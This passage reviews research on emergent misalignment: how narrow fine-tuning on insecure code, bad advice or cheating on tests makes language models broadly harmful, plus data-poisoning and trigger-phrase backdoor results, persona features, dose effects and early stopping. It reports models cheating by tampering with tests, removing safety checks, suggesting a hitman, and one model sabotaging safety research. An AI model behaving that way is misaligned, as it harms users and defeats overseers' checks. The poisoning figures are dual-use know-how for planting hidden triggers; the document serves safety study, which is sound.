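The goblin habit spread to conversations unrelated to the Nerdy personality, but it did little harm. Emergent misalignment also spreads from a narrow fault, such as insecure code in the training data, but the resulting behaviour is harmful. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) note in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict this effect.

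### Six thousand insecure programs

The original experiment became public in February 2025 and appeared in the journal *Nature* in January 2026. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security hole and no comment to warn the user. None of the requests mentioned security. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code in the answer also lets everyone with access to the computer read, change and run the copy.

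On new programming tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as it was trained to. Its answers to eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming also changed. It suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband, and told a bored user to look for expired medicines that might make them woozy. A second model rated the answers for harm, and 20% counted as misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and close to zero for fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini.

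Every training example is faulty, so the error is small only in the sense that it is limited to a narrow task. The experiment therefore tests how broadly the model's behaviour changes in response.

Affected models still often answer normally. Four in five of GPT-4o's answers were not misaligned, and the model usually still refused openly harmful requests. If every question had the same 20% chance of getting a misaligned answer, a tester who asked three questions once each would see nothing wrong about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). When Betley and colleagues asked for answers written as Python code, which resembled the training data, every model gave misaligned answers more often, including some that had seemed unaffected.

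### The same code for a class

In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code, for instance to use in a class. Models trained on this version did not show similar misbehaviour, so insecure code cannot be the whole cause.

Betley and colleagues conclude that the intent implied by the training examples matters as well as their content. A programmer who plants a security hole in a customer's software without saying so is careless or malicious, while one who gives the same code to a teacher who asked for it is being helpful. According to the supplement to their paper, the best current explanation is that the model infers a malicious intention behind the data and carries it into other contexts. The model need not reason about motives to do this. Secret sabotage appears alongside other harmful behaviour in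 human writing, so training a model on sabotage may also bring out the other behaviour, much as a style of speaking may have brought out other behaviour in Grok.

A simpler explanation may be that any large change damages the model. GPT-4o would probably write vulnerable code for a teacher who asked for it, so the classroom examples may require little change, while the original examples contradict its usual behaviour and require more.

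Another control counts against this. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, which also contradicts the models' usual behaviour. These "jailbroken" models complied with such requests but did not become broadly malicious, and neither did models trained on secure code. The direction of the change therefore seems to matter as well as its size.

### Bad advice and rewarded mistakes

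Insecure code was one of the weaker ways to produce the effect. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) wrote three sets of bad advice, on medicine, finance and extreme sports. One answer was that a kayaker heading for white water doesn't strictly need a helmet or life jacket. After training on one of these sets, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 18% to 39% of the time, and fewer than 1% of its answers were incoherent. A programming version of the same model, trained on the insecure code, gave misaligned answers 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33%. Of the sports-trained model's misaligned answers, 90% were not about sport.

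*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on wrong advice in eight fields, including law, car maintenance and mathematics. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested things such as robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice in the same fields did not have this effect.

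Models trained on subtly wrong advice became slightly more misaligned than models trained on absurd advice, such as never seeing a doctor. The scoring explains some of the difference, because models trained on absurd advice more often gave absurd answers, which the grader classed as incoherent rather than misaligned.

Rewards can cause broad misalignment, just as examples can. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader designed to reward inaccurate answers (J close to −1, in the terms used for faulty graders). Misalignment grew as training went on, though the model also became less coherent. Because a score contains far less information than a written answer, Wang and colleagues suggest that training can easily produce broad misalignment, perhaps because the model already represents it.

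Reward hacking is a more likely route to broad misbehaviour in ordinary training. Wang and colleagues studied a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by tampering with the tests, which it did about 80% of the time. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of such cheating. Neither model gave any misaligned answers on their main test of 44 questions, but both changed in ways that a developer looking only for talk of hitmen and world domination would have missed. Both became more likely to answer confidently when a question required a tool they didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of a task. GPT-4o also invented more facts about events after its training data ended.

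In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a broader effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Their model learned to cheat in coding environments that Anthropic uses for real training, and then became misaligned. The two companies used different models, tasks and tests, so their results may be compatible. Both suggest that a model that learns to exploit a faulty grader may also change in other ways.

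### Removing refusals in one subject

Developers sometimes want a model to refuse less in a single field, for example so that a security company can use it to study attacks. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, collected a model's own refusals in one field and trained the model to make them less likely. Unlike the bad-advice experiments, this method requires no training on harmful answers. The table gives the percentage of test prompts that Mistral-7B refused.

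| Subject of the prompt | Original model | After removing cybersecurity refusals | After removing safety refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 6 | 10 |
| Safety | 94 | 64 | 37 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 94.5 | 39.5 |
| Medical and legal | 46 | 40 | 17 |
| Privacy | 28 | 28 | 9.5 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99 | 96.5 |

The cybersecurity change mainly affected cybersecurity and safety, but the safety change spread to almost everything and reduced refusals on cybersecurity more than refusals on safety itself. Mushtaq and colleagues found a partial explanation in the original model. Its internal representation of safety overlapped with those of all the other subjects, while its representation of cybersecurity overlapped mainly with that of safety.

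"Safety" is a broad category, though, so the spread is less surprising than the spread from insecure code to advice about hiring a hitman. The experiment also measured only refusals, and a model that has stopped refusing is more like Betley and colleagues' jailbroken control than like a model that volunteers harmful advice.

### Old bird names

Narrow fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour broadly even when the training data is harmless and has no errors that matter. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for a species of bird and the assistant gives a name that people used in the 19th century but no longer use. The model then behaved as if it were the 19th century. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and gave the number of US states as 38.

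Training on the former German names of cities now in Poland or the Czech Republic made the model respond as if it were in Germany in the 1920s to 1940s. Training it to name only Israeli dishes led to partisan answers about Israeli politics. A more dangerous case used 90 facts that match Hitler's biography, such as a taste for Wagner. No single fact is harmful or identifies Hitler, but the model trained on them adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. Checking the examples one at a time would have given no reason to reject any of them.

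Betley, Cocola and colleagues explain these results with Bayesian reasoning, in which the probability of a hypothesis depends on how well it fits the data and how plausible it was beforehand:

log P(*H* | data) = log P(data | *H*) + log P(*H*) + constant

Suppose a modern assistant gives an archaic bird name 1% of the time and a 19th-century speaker does so half the time. Each archaic name is then 50 times as probable from the 19th-century speaker, and 208 examples favour that hypothesis by a factor of about 10³⁵³. But a modern assistant that talks like a 19th-century speaker only when asked about birds would fit the examples equally well. Because all the examples concern birds, the choice between these two hypotheses depends on their prior plausibility. The text a model learns from before fine-tuning contains many 19th-century speakers and presumably nobody who talks like one only about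 birds, so the ordinary 19th-century speaker is more plausible.

The same argument applies to the insecure code. "Harmful to users" and "harmful to users in programming" fit the 6,000 examples equally well. But fine-tuning is not literally Bayesian inference, and Betley, Cocola and colleagues acknowledge that explaining a generalisation afterwards is different from predicting it. Few people would have guessed in advance that training a model on bird names would change its answer about the number of US states.

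### Why the model doesn't learn the narrow rule

Soligo and colleagues tested whether models learn broad misbehaviour more easily than narrow misbehaviour. A model can learn to give bad medical advice and little else, but in their experiments this required adding a KL penalty during training. The internal changes that produced broad misbehaviour fitted the training data better than those that produced the narrow kind, withstood disturbances better and had more effect on the model's predictions for text like its pre-training data. Broad misbehaviour is plausibly easier to learn because a narrow rule has to detect the subject as well as change the advice.

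If models learn broad misbehaviour because it is a simpler solution than the narrow one, giving them more capacity to learn a complicated solution should reduce broad misbehaviour. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports a test of this with LoRA, a method that freezes the original model and trains a small addition to it. The addition's rank limits how many independent changes it can make. As the rank rose from 1 to 64 in a 32-billion-parameter model, broad misalignment fell close to zero while the model wrote more insecure code, as the theory predicts.

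Smaller models did not show this pattern, and training more parameters does not always prevent misalignment. Turner and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad advice and still found misalignment rates of up to 36%. Changing the learning schedule may not help either. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* describes 29 schedules for one model and subject, none of which improved behaviour elsewhere while fitting the training data equally well.

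*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) reports a result that is harder for this theory to explain. Saxena trained three models only on harmful medical advice, and every request ended with an instruction to put the reply between a start tag and an end tag. The training data had no harmless examples that could have taught the models to behave well without the tags. If the broadest rule were always the easiest to learn, the models should have misbehaved with or without the tags.

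| Model | Misaligned answers with the tag instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12.2% | 1.0% |

Every example was about medicine and contained the tags. The models tied their misbehaviour to the tags but not to medicine, and the theory doesn't explain why the tags were so much easier to learn as a condition. Two paraphrases of the instruction still produced misbehaviour rates of 10% and 11% in Qwen, so the models had not simply memorised it. When Saxena instead required replies to begin with "it looks like a duck", changing "looks" to "quacks" at test time raised the rate from 17.5% to 23.8%.

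Containment was weaker for financial advice, where 6% to 16% of answers were misaligned even without the instruction. A developer who tested the medical models with ordinary questions would still have found almost nothing wrong.

### A bad character inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of the broad misbehaviour inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, each a direction in the space of that activity. From 2.1 million features, they selected those that became more active after fine-tuning on wrong advice, then tested what each one did.

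One feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity made the model give malicious answers without any fine-tuning, while subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. Several other features concern sarcasm. The researchers' explanation is that the model learned to imitate many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on faulty examples strengthens the characters who would give such answers. For example, a character who deliberately gives bad car advice may also recommend robbing a bank. The phrase "bad boy persona" sometimes appeared in the reasoning of o3-mini models after they were rewarded for mistakes in training, which fits this explanation.

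Because researchers added and removed the feature directly, this is stronger evidence than a correlation. Still, one character may not explain every case. The feature was also more active in the GPT-4o model that had learned to cheat on software tests, yet that model gave no misaligned answers on the main test. The kind of misbehaviour also varied with the training data. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned control or privacy violations, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful recommendations.

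If a single internal direction caused all emergent misalignment, removing it should reduce misalignment whatever the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, using a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model. They extracted a misalignment direction from each fine-tuned version and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.77 between the medical and financial directions, but −0.04 between the medical and insecure-code directions. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised the rate to 15.3%.

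This contradicts the idea that Olmo has a single shared direction, but it does not necessarily contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that the same feature appeared in GPT-4o after training on code and after training on advice. The two groups studied different models and used different methods to find their directions. Li and colleagues' direction for the code-trained model may also include other effects of training on code.

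### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues offer an explanation of broad misbehaviour that doesn't depend on the model adopting a character. Using the model's internal representations before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 real chat requests lay from the average training request. After fine-tuning, requests closer to that average tended to draw more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data.

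Faulty training data in one subject therefore causes the most misbehaviour on requests that resemble that data, and less as requests become less similar. This explains why asking for Python increased misalignment in models trained on code. It also fits Saxena's results, if the tag instruction makes a question more like the training examples.

Distance depends on form as well as subject. Misalignment fell by an average of 52.5% when Li and colleagues rewrote the same content as programming tasks instead of requests for advice. If implied intent alone explained the misalignment, this drop would not be expected, since a wrong answer about blood donation is just as bad inside a program.

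The correlation somewhat overstates the support for the theory. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 requests at similar distances, which removes much of the variation between individual requests. They also reported the layer of the model that gave the best result, although many other layers showed the same trend. And while distance predicts which requests will draw malicious answers from a model trained on bad medical advice, it doesn't explain why the answers are malicious rather than merely wrong.

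Distance also predicts poorly when a question's wording changes but its meaning does not. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of the eight standard questions and averaged the harm scores of 30 answers to each version. The average for the same question varied by 52 to 74 points on a 100-point scale, and distance barely predicted which versions would be worse. A more complicated measure, fitted to the fine-tuned models' answers, did better. Emergent misalignment is therefore sensitive to wording, as ordinary accuracy is.

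To test the persona theory, Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with the same models prompted to act evil. Harm fell with distance in the fine-tuned models but showed no overall relationship to distance in the prompted ones. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to an evil persona. However, the prompted models differed widely, with a correlation of −0.66 in Olmo and +0.69 in Gemma. A persona that fine-tuning had linked to certain contexts could also appear less often as questions moved away from those contexts, so the fall in harm with distance may not rule out an evil persona.

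### Doubts about the effect

Some misalignment may follow from almost any odd training data. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, repeated two earlier experiments with Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned it on unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and separately on crude answers about excrement. Neither dataset contains harmful advice, yet 5.9% of the model's coherent answers were misaligned after training on the aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after training on the crude answers. Gupta and colleagues treat these rates as a baseline that studies should subtract before attributing misalignment to a particular mechanism.

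Against that baseline, the 6% that Turner and colleagues found in the code-trained Qwen model means little. The 20% for GPT-4o and the rates of up to 40% after bad advice are much higher, although the baseline may differ between models. The old bird names also suggest another reading of the crude answers, which is that they could imply a character just as insecure code does. People who reply to ordinary questions with jokes about excrement may be ruder or more reckless in general.

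Gupta and colleagues ask researchers to provide separate evidence that behaviour changed, that the change matters in use, and that a particular mechanism caused it. They don't argue that the effect is unreal. Many studies use about 50 questions, sometimes fewer than ten, and the measured rate of misbehaviour depends on which judge scores the answers. Fine-tuning can also damage a model's general abilities or its original safety training, and this damage may look like a new malicious tendency.

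Three of the same researchers later worked on a larger test, reported in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). The team fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour with 3,202 test items, leaving out items about the subject of the training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same requests with good answers. They expressed each change in misbehaviour as a fraction of the largest possible increase, so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5.

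Averaged over all the datasets, the change ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear link to model size. The controls stayed near zero, which is good evidence that the faulty answers, rather than fine-tuning in general, caused most of the change. Some of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, since its results on ordinary tests fell by almost seven points. Qwen3.8's unusual architecture may have limited what this kind of fine-tuning could alter, so its low score is not proof that the model is immune.

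Domingues and colleagues also found that training these models on insecure code, as in the first experiment, produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' eight questions. However, discrimination rose by 0.18 on the larger test. Training on insecure code therefore does not reliably produce the dramatic answers seen in the first experiment, but it can change behaviour outside programming even when those answers are absent.

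The evidence that the effect is easy to reverse has also weakened. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated misalignment in a GPT-4o model they had trained on insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on bad and good financial advice. About 40 good examples seemed to restore the model and even protect it against a second round of bad ones. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched their lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. They tested only one model, so this doesn't overturn the GPT-4o result.

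Most of the faulty data in this research comes from language models told to give bad answers. Errors in an airline's data would more often be honest mistakes by staff. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on real human mistakes, including about 5,000 poor answers to mathematics questions and 6,000 insecure functions from public software. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but these models had become incoherent, and correct human data had nearly the same effect. Among versions that were still coherent, misalignment was below 1% for every human dataset. The toxic persona feature was not very active either. Ordinary human mistakes did not produce emergent misalignment here, though Wang and colleagues don't rule out that more clearly malicious human data could.

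## How much faulty data it takes

In most of those experiments, every training example was faulty. An airline's data would be mostly correct, with perhaps ten wrong answers about baggage among 10,000 examples. Whether ten is too many depends on the rest of the data, the size of the model, how long training lasts and how fast it changes the parameters.

### The share of faulty examples

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples and varied the share that was faulty. With subtly wrong health advice, the models began giving misaligned answers to unrelated questions once 25% of the examples were faulty. With insecure code, misalignment appeared only at 75% and was mild. When the share of faulty examples was low, the models gave no misaligned answers (0%), which looks like a threshold.

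The model's internal activity changed at a lower share of faulty data than its measured behaviour did. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the examples were faulty, for both code and health advice. The threshold for misbehaviour may therefore appear partly because the test can miss rare cases.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with helpful answers to everyday requests, whereas Wang and colleagues had mixed it with secure code. They then asked the eight standard questions both in the usual way and with an added instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure training examples. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

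| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, usual questions | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, usual questions | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4 | 22.3 | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% | below 0.4 | 25.0 | below 2.1 | 43.3 |

On the usual questions, both models seemed almost normal even when insecure code made up 90% of the training examples. In the original experiment, GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time. With the Python format, misalignment was already visible in both models when insecure code made up 5% of the examples. It rose steeply at low shares and then levelled off. Between 20% and 90% insecure code, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose by only about an eighth.

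Wang and colleagues saw misalignment on ordinary questions when 75% of the data was faulty, while Dubiński and colleagues saw almost none at 90%. The kind of correct data used may explain the difference. A model can fit the data by misbehaving only around code if all the correct examples are conversations, but not if they are also code, because subject then no longer separates correct examples from faulty ones. However, the two groups also used different questions and graders, and Domingues and colleagues warn that such choices make rates from different studies hard to compare.

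The feature that separates bad training examples from good ones can be an everyday subject. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 4.3% were misaligned when the question was about making quick money in the maritime industry. If an airline trained a model on data whose only bad examples concerned baggage, the model might behave badly only in conversations that mention bags.

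Averages also hide irregular changes on individual questions. With insecure code and the Python format, average misalignment over the eight questions rose steadily with the share of faulty data. On some questions, however, misalignment appeared abruptly above a certain share, and on others it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three key shares to check that these patterns were not due to chance.

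The effect of faulty data can also grow faster as its share increases. *PoisonBench* (2024) planted replies mentioning a particular name in preference data, in which each example marks one of two replies as better. The logarithm of how often the trained model used the name rose linearly with the share of planted data. In one fitted equation the slope was 58. If the logarithm is natural, each extra percentage point multiplied the frequency by about 1.8, and five points multiplied it by about 18. A developer who assumed that each point would add as much as the first would badly underestimate the effect of five points.

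### The number of faulty examples

Wang and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed, so the share and the number of faulty examples rose together, and 25% faulty data always meant 1,500 faulty examples. Their result therefore can't show whether the share or the number mattered. Separating the two requires changing the amount of correct data.

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data that were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, or about one in 600,000.

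Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The researchers taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger, using training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the switch worked more than 80% of the time once the set contained 50 to 90 planted examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest set and less than 0.1% of the largest.

The researchers also fitted equations to the success rates, which follow an S-shaped curve in which the first few faulty examples have almost no effect, the next few produce most of the increase and the rest add little. In the equations for fine-tuning, increasing the training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of faulty examples needed by only about three to five. The exact equations are uncertain, because small changes to the data or to the permitted mathematical operations can produce different ones.

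Correct data probably had so little effect because it didn't contradict the planted examples. A normal document without the trigger doesn't show the model what to do after the trigger. The airline's wrong baggage answers, however, conflict with correct answers to the same question. Supervised fine-tuning pushes a model towards giving each answer as often as it appears in the data, so the effect of wrong answers depends on their share among similar examples. If ten of 20 answers about the suitcase limit are wrong, the model should learn to give the wrong limit about half the time. Adding 180 correct answers to that question would lower this to about 5%, while adding 100,000 correct answers about refunds might not change it at all.

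The number of faulty examples needed has only been shown to stay constant across dataset sizes for simple planted behaviours, such as gibberish, a change of language or compliance with harmful requests. More complex behaviour may need more examples, and that number may grow with the dataset. The researchers also didn't show that the planted behaviour survives the full training a released model receives. In a small test, 50 to 100 corrective examples greatly weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's planted switch to German.

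### When correct data strengthens a fault

Adding correct data can also make things worse. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with old bird names on a small model, Qwen3-8B, using the same user name in every archaic example. After training on 600 of these examples, the model sounded like a 19th-century speaker in 8.1% of its answers to prompts containing that name. Adding 20,000 examples with other user names and current bird names to the training data raised the rate to 71.9%, while answers to prompts with other user names stayed mostly modern.

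The researchers found the same pattern with a different hidden behaviour, answering in German. Training on 5,000 examples alone had no effect, but when they added 100,000 clean examples, the model answered in German for 72.0% of prompts with the right name. Training on the 5,000 examples alone for as many steps still had no effect, so longer training was not the cause.

When the total was fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect rose and then fell as the share of faulty examples increased. The model answered in German 58.7% of the time when 30% of the examples were faulty, but never when all or none were. A developer who trained a model on only the suspicious examples would have concluded that they were harmless.

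The change was smaller for misalignment. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on 970 examples of cheating on simple tasks, with a prompt that gave passing the grading as the model's only goal. Under that prompt, the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4.3% before training to 6.7% after. When they replaced 80% of the examples with honest answers under an ordinary prompt, leaving about 194 faulty ones, the rate rose to 15.7% under the grading prompt but stayed at 4.5% under the ordinary one. These figures come from the point in each run where misalignment was highest, so they may overstate the rate at the end of training.

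Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. Every faulty example contains both a task, such as naming a bird, and a marker, such as the user name. With only faulty examples, training can attribute the odd behaviour to either, and it favours the task because that is the larger feature of the input. Outside the task, the behaviour then disappears. Correct examples of the same task without the marker rule out this explanation and leave the marker. The predicted strength of the behaviour when the marker appears in an ordinary conversation is:

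L = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* *n*꜀))

*n*ₚ is the number of faulty examples, *n*꜀ is the number of correct ones, and *q* measures how closely the correct examples resemble the faulty ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the marker, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and 5,000 faulty examples, L is 3% without correct data, 63% with 5,000 closely matching correct examples and 76% with 100,000. L stays at 3% if the correct data is unrelated.

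The experiments roughly fit this account. Removing the name from all the examples eliminated the German answers in all nine settings tested. In the misalignment experiment, the rate was 9.7% when general instructions replaced the matching honest answers and 6.0% when mathematics problems did, no higher than with the faulty examples alone. A minimum number of faulty examples was still necessary. Even with 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 faulty ones to learn to answer in German. The account doesn't explain why another small model, Gemma-3-4b, learned to do so from about 50,000 faulty examples and no clean ones.

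The conditions for this effect could arise by accident. Suppose one contractor wrote all the airline's bad answers and pasted a ticket number at the top of each request, while other staff wrote good answers without ticket numbers. Adding more good answers could teach the assistant to behave badly whenever it sees a ticket number. But the evidence comes from two small language models and an image classifier, with data the researchers designed for the purpose. In earlier studies that Clarke and colleagues review, clean data usually had no effect, weakened the fault or limited it to inputs containing the trigger. In one, the model did not learn a planted behaviour when examples of it made up less than about 5% of the preference data.

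### Training length and learning rate

The same faulty data does more harm when a model trains on it for longer. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. They scored each model's completions of 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A model counted as misaligned if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one. Most models had two training runs, and seven runs in all ended in misalignment.

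Schreiber and Goldstein then went back through saved copies of each model to find the last one without a significant difference. The table shows how much of the insecure coding skill that copy had already learned.

| Model | Last step without misalignment, of 40 | Share of the task learned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 98.5% |
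| Qwen3-235B, first run | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87.2% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs they had learned at least 90%, so stopping those runs early would have reduced task performance only slightly.

The models went through the data once, in batches of 128. A copy saved at step 8 had therefore seen about 1,000 faulty examples, compared with more than 5,000 by the end, so the experiment can't separate the effects of longer training from those of more faulty data. The test for whether a copy is safe is also lenient, because a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real.

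Early stopping worked much less well with bad medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after only 38.6% of the improvement in training loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts its training examples. None completed 90% of that improvement before becoming misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that reckless medical advice is too close in meaning to the test's questions about harm for a model to learn the advice without also changing how it answers those questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports a similar link in the Qwen and Phi-4 families, where answers to unrelated questions became more harmful as the loss on the narrow training data fell.

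A copy that passes the test may also retain some of the fault. Schreiber and Goldstein gave early-stopped models system prompts that invited bad behaviour. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, almost as often as the fully trained version (52% to 53%) and much more often than the version trained on secure code (21% to 27%). Early stopping seemed to prevent more of the damage in DeepSeek-V3.1. When prompted to be evil, the early-stopped version gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 74% after full training and 36% after training on secure code.

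The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, so lowering it resembles training for less time. Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't get copies of GPT-4o from partway through training on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so they reduced the learning rate to 3% of the default. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task, while the gap in alignment between the insecure and secure versions shrank by 76.5%. They tried only one reduced rate.

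The number of planted examples needed to create a trigger also depends on the learning rate. In the constant-number experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 90 planted examples to switch language reliably at the lowest rate tested and 20 at a rate 16 times higher. This 4.5-fold drop is large but far from proportional to the change in learning rate.

The learning rate also affects which mistakes matter most. Many developers lower it gradually during training. When the researchers did this with Llama-3.1-8B, planted examples at the end had little effect because the updates were tiny by then. At a constant rate, about 100 examples at the end were very effective. Examples at the start mostly lost their effect as the model trained on clean data afterwards. The effect of ten wrong baggage answers could therefore depend on where they fall in the training order.

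### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

Only two of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion), became misaligned in both runs on insecure code. Three others became misaligned in one run. Across these 12 models and GPT-4o, the correlation between size and severity of misalignment was 0.67.

That correlation depends heavily on a few models above 200 billion parameters, and OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's size, so its position on the chart is based on an outside estimate. Size alone also isn't sufficient, since DeepSeek-V3.1-Base is as large as DeepSeek-V3.1 but became misaligned in only one of its two runs. The correlation was stronger with medical advice, at 0.90, but even the 4-billion-parameter model was affected. Schreiber and Goldstein's apparent minimum of about 200 billion parameters may therefore apply only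 to insecure code.

Owain Evans (2025), a co-author of the original experiment and leader of the research group Truthful AI, reported in his talk *Emergent Misalignment* that the effect was stronger in the newer GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o. According to the summary of an 80,000 Hours podcast interview by Qureshi (2026), stronger models are more vulnerable than weaker ones. Evans is more cautious in the interview itself. He says that researchers don't understand the relationship well, but that bigger models don't seem to avoid the problem and can be more deceptive once misaligned.

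Schreiber and Goldstein's results also show a larger effect in larger models, so they don't conflict with this. They and Evans differ mainly on how worrying the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein emphasise that most open models escaped it and that careful training can often prevent it, while Evans emphasises that capable models can do more damage when prevention fails. In the interview he describes a model at Anthropic that learned to cheat and then tried to sabotage real safety research, which a model too weak to help with the code could hardly have done.

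The results of Domingues and colleagues are harder to fit to a simple rule about size, because their most affected model had only 14 billion parameters. Size also doesn't determine strength, since a new small model can outperform an old large one. A developer can't safely assume that a small model is immune, or that a result from a small model will hold for a large one.

### Sudden changes during training

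Misalignment sometimes seems to appear suddenly. In Schreiber and Goldstein's first run with DeepSeek-V3.1, the insecure version stayed close to the secure one until step 8, then deteriorated sharply. They cite Arnold and Lörch, who divided the change during fine-tuning into phases. Alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour and deteriorated last, after the changes in style had peaked. A developer who monitored overall change would therefore see most of it before the dangerous change began.

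A scoring cut-off can make a gradual change look sudden. Many studies count an answer as misaligned only if a judge scores it below 30 out of 100. If training lowered every answer's score steadily from 50 to 10 over 100 steps, the misalignment rate would jump from 0% to 100% at step 50. A cut-off can't fully explain the DeepSeek result, because Schreiber and Goldstein compared average scores, which don't depend on one.

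Other researchers have looked for a sudden change in the model's parameters. Turner and colleagues trained a small set of parameters added to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and reported that the direction of training changed abruptly as the model became misaligned. If this change reliably accompanied misalignment, developers could watch for it without grading any answers.

Rao and colleagues tested this with the same kind of model and risky financial advice. At each step, they compared how the model's parameters had moved over the previous five steps with how they moved over the next five. They saw a turn at about step 200 in the first round of bad advice. When they switched to good advice, misaligned answers soon became rare, but there was no comparable turn. A second round of bad advice didn't produce one either. They also found no clear spike in the size of the updates like the one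 Turner and colleagues had reported. These results come from one model and one main dataset, so they don't rule out real transitions, but they do show that a turn in the parameters is an unreliable warning sign.

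## How to measure whether a response is proportionate

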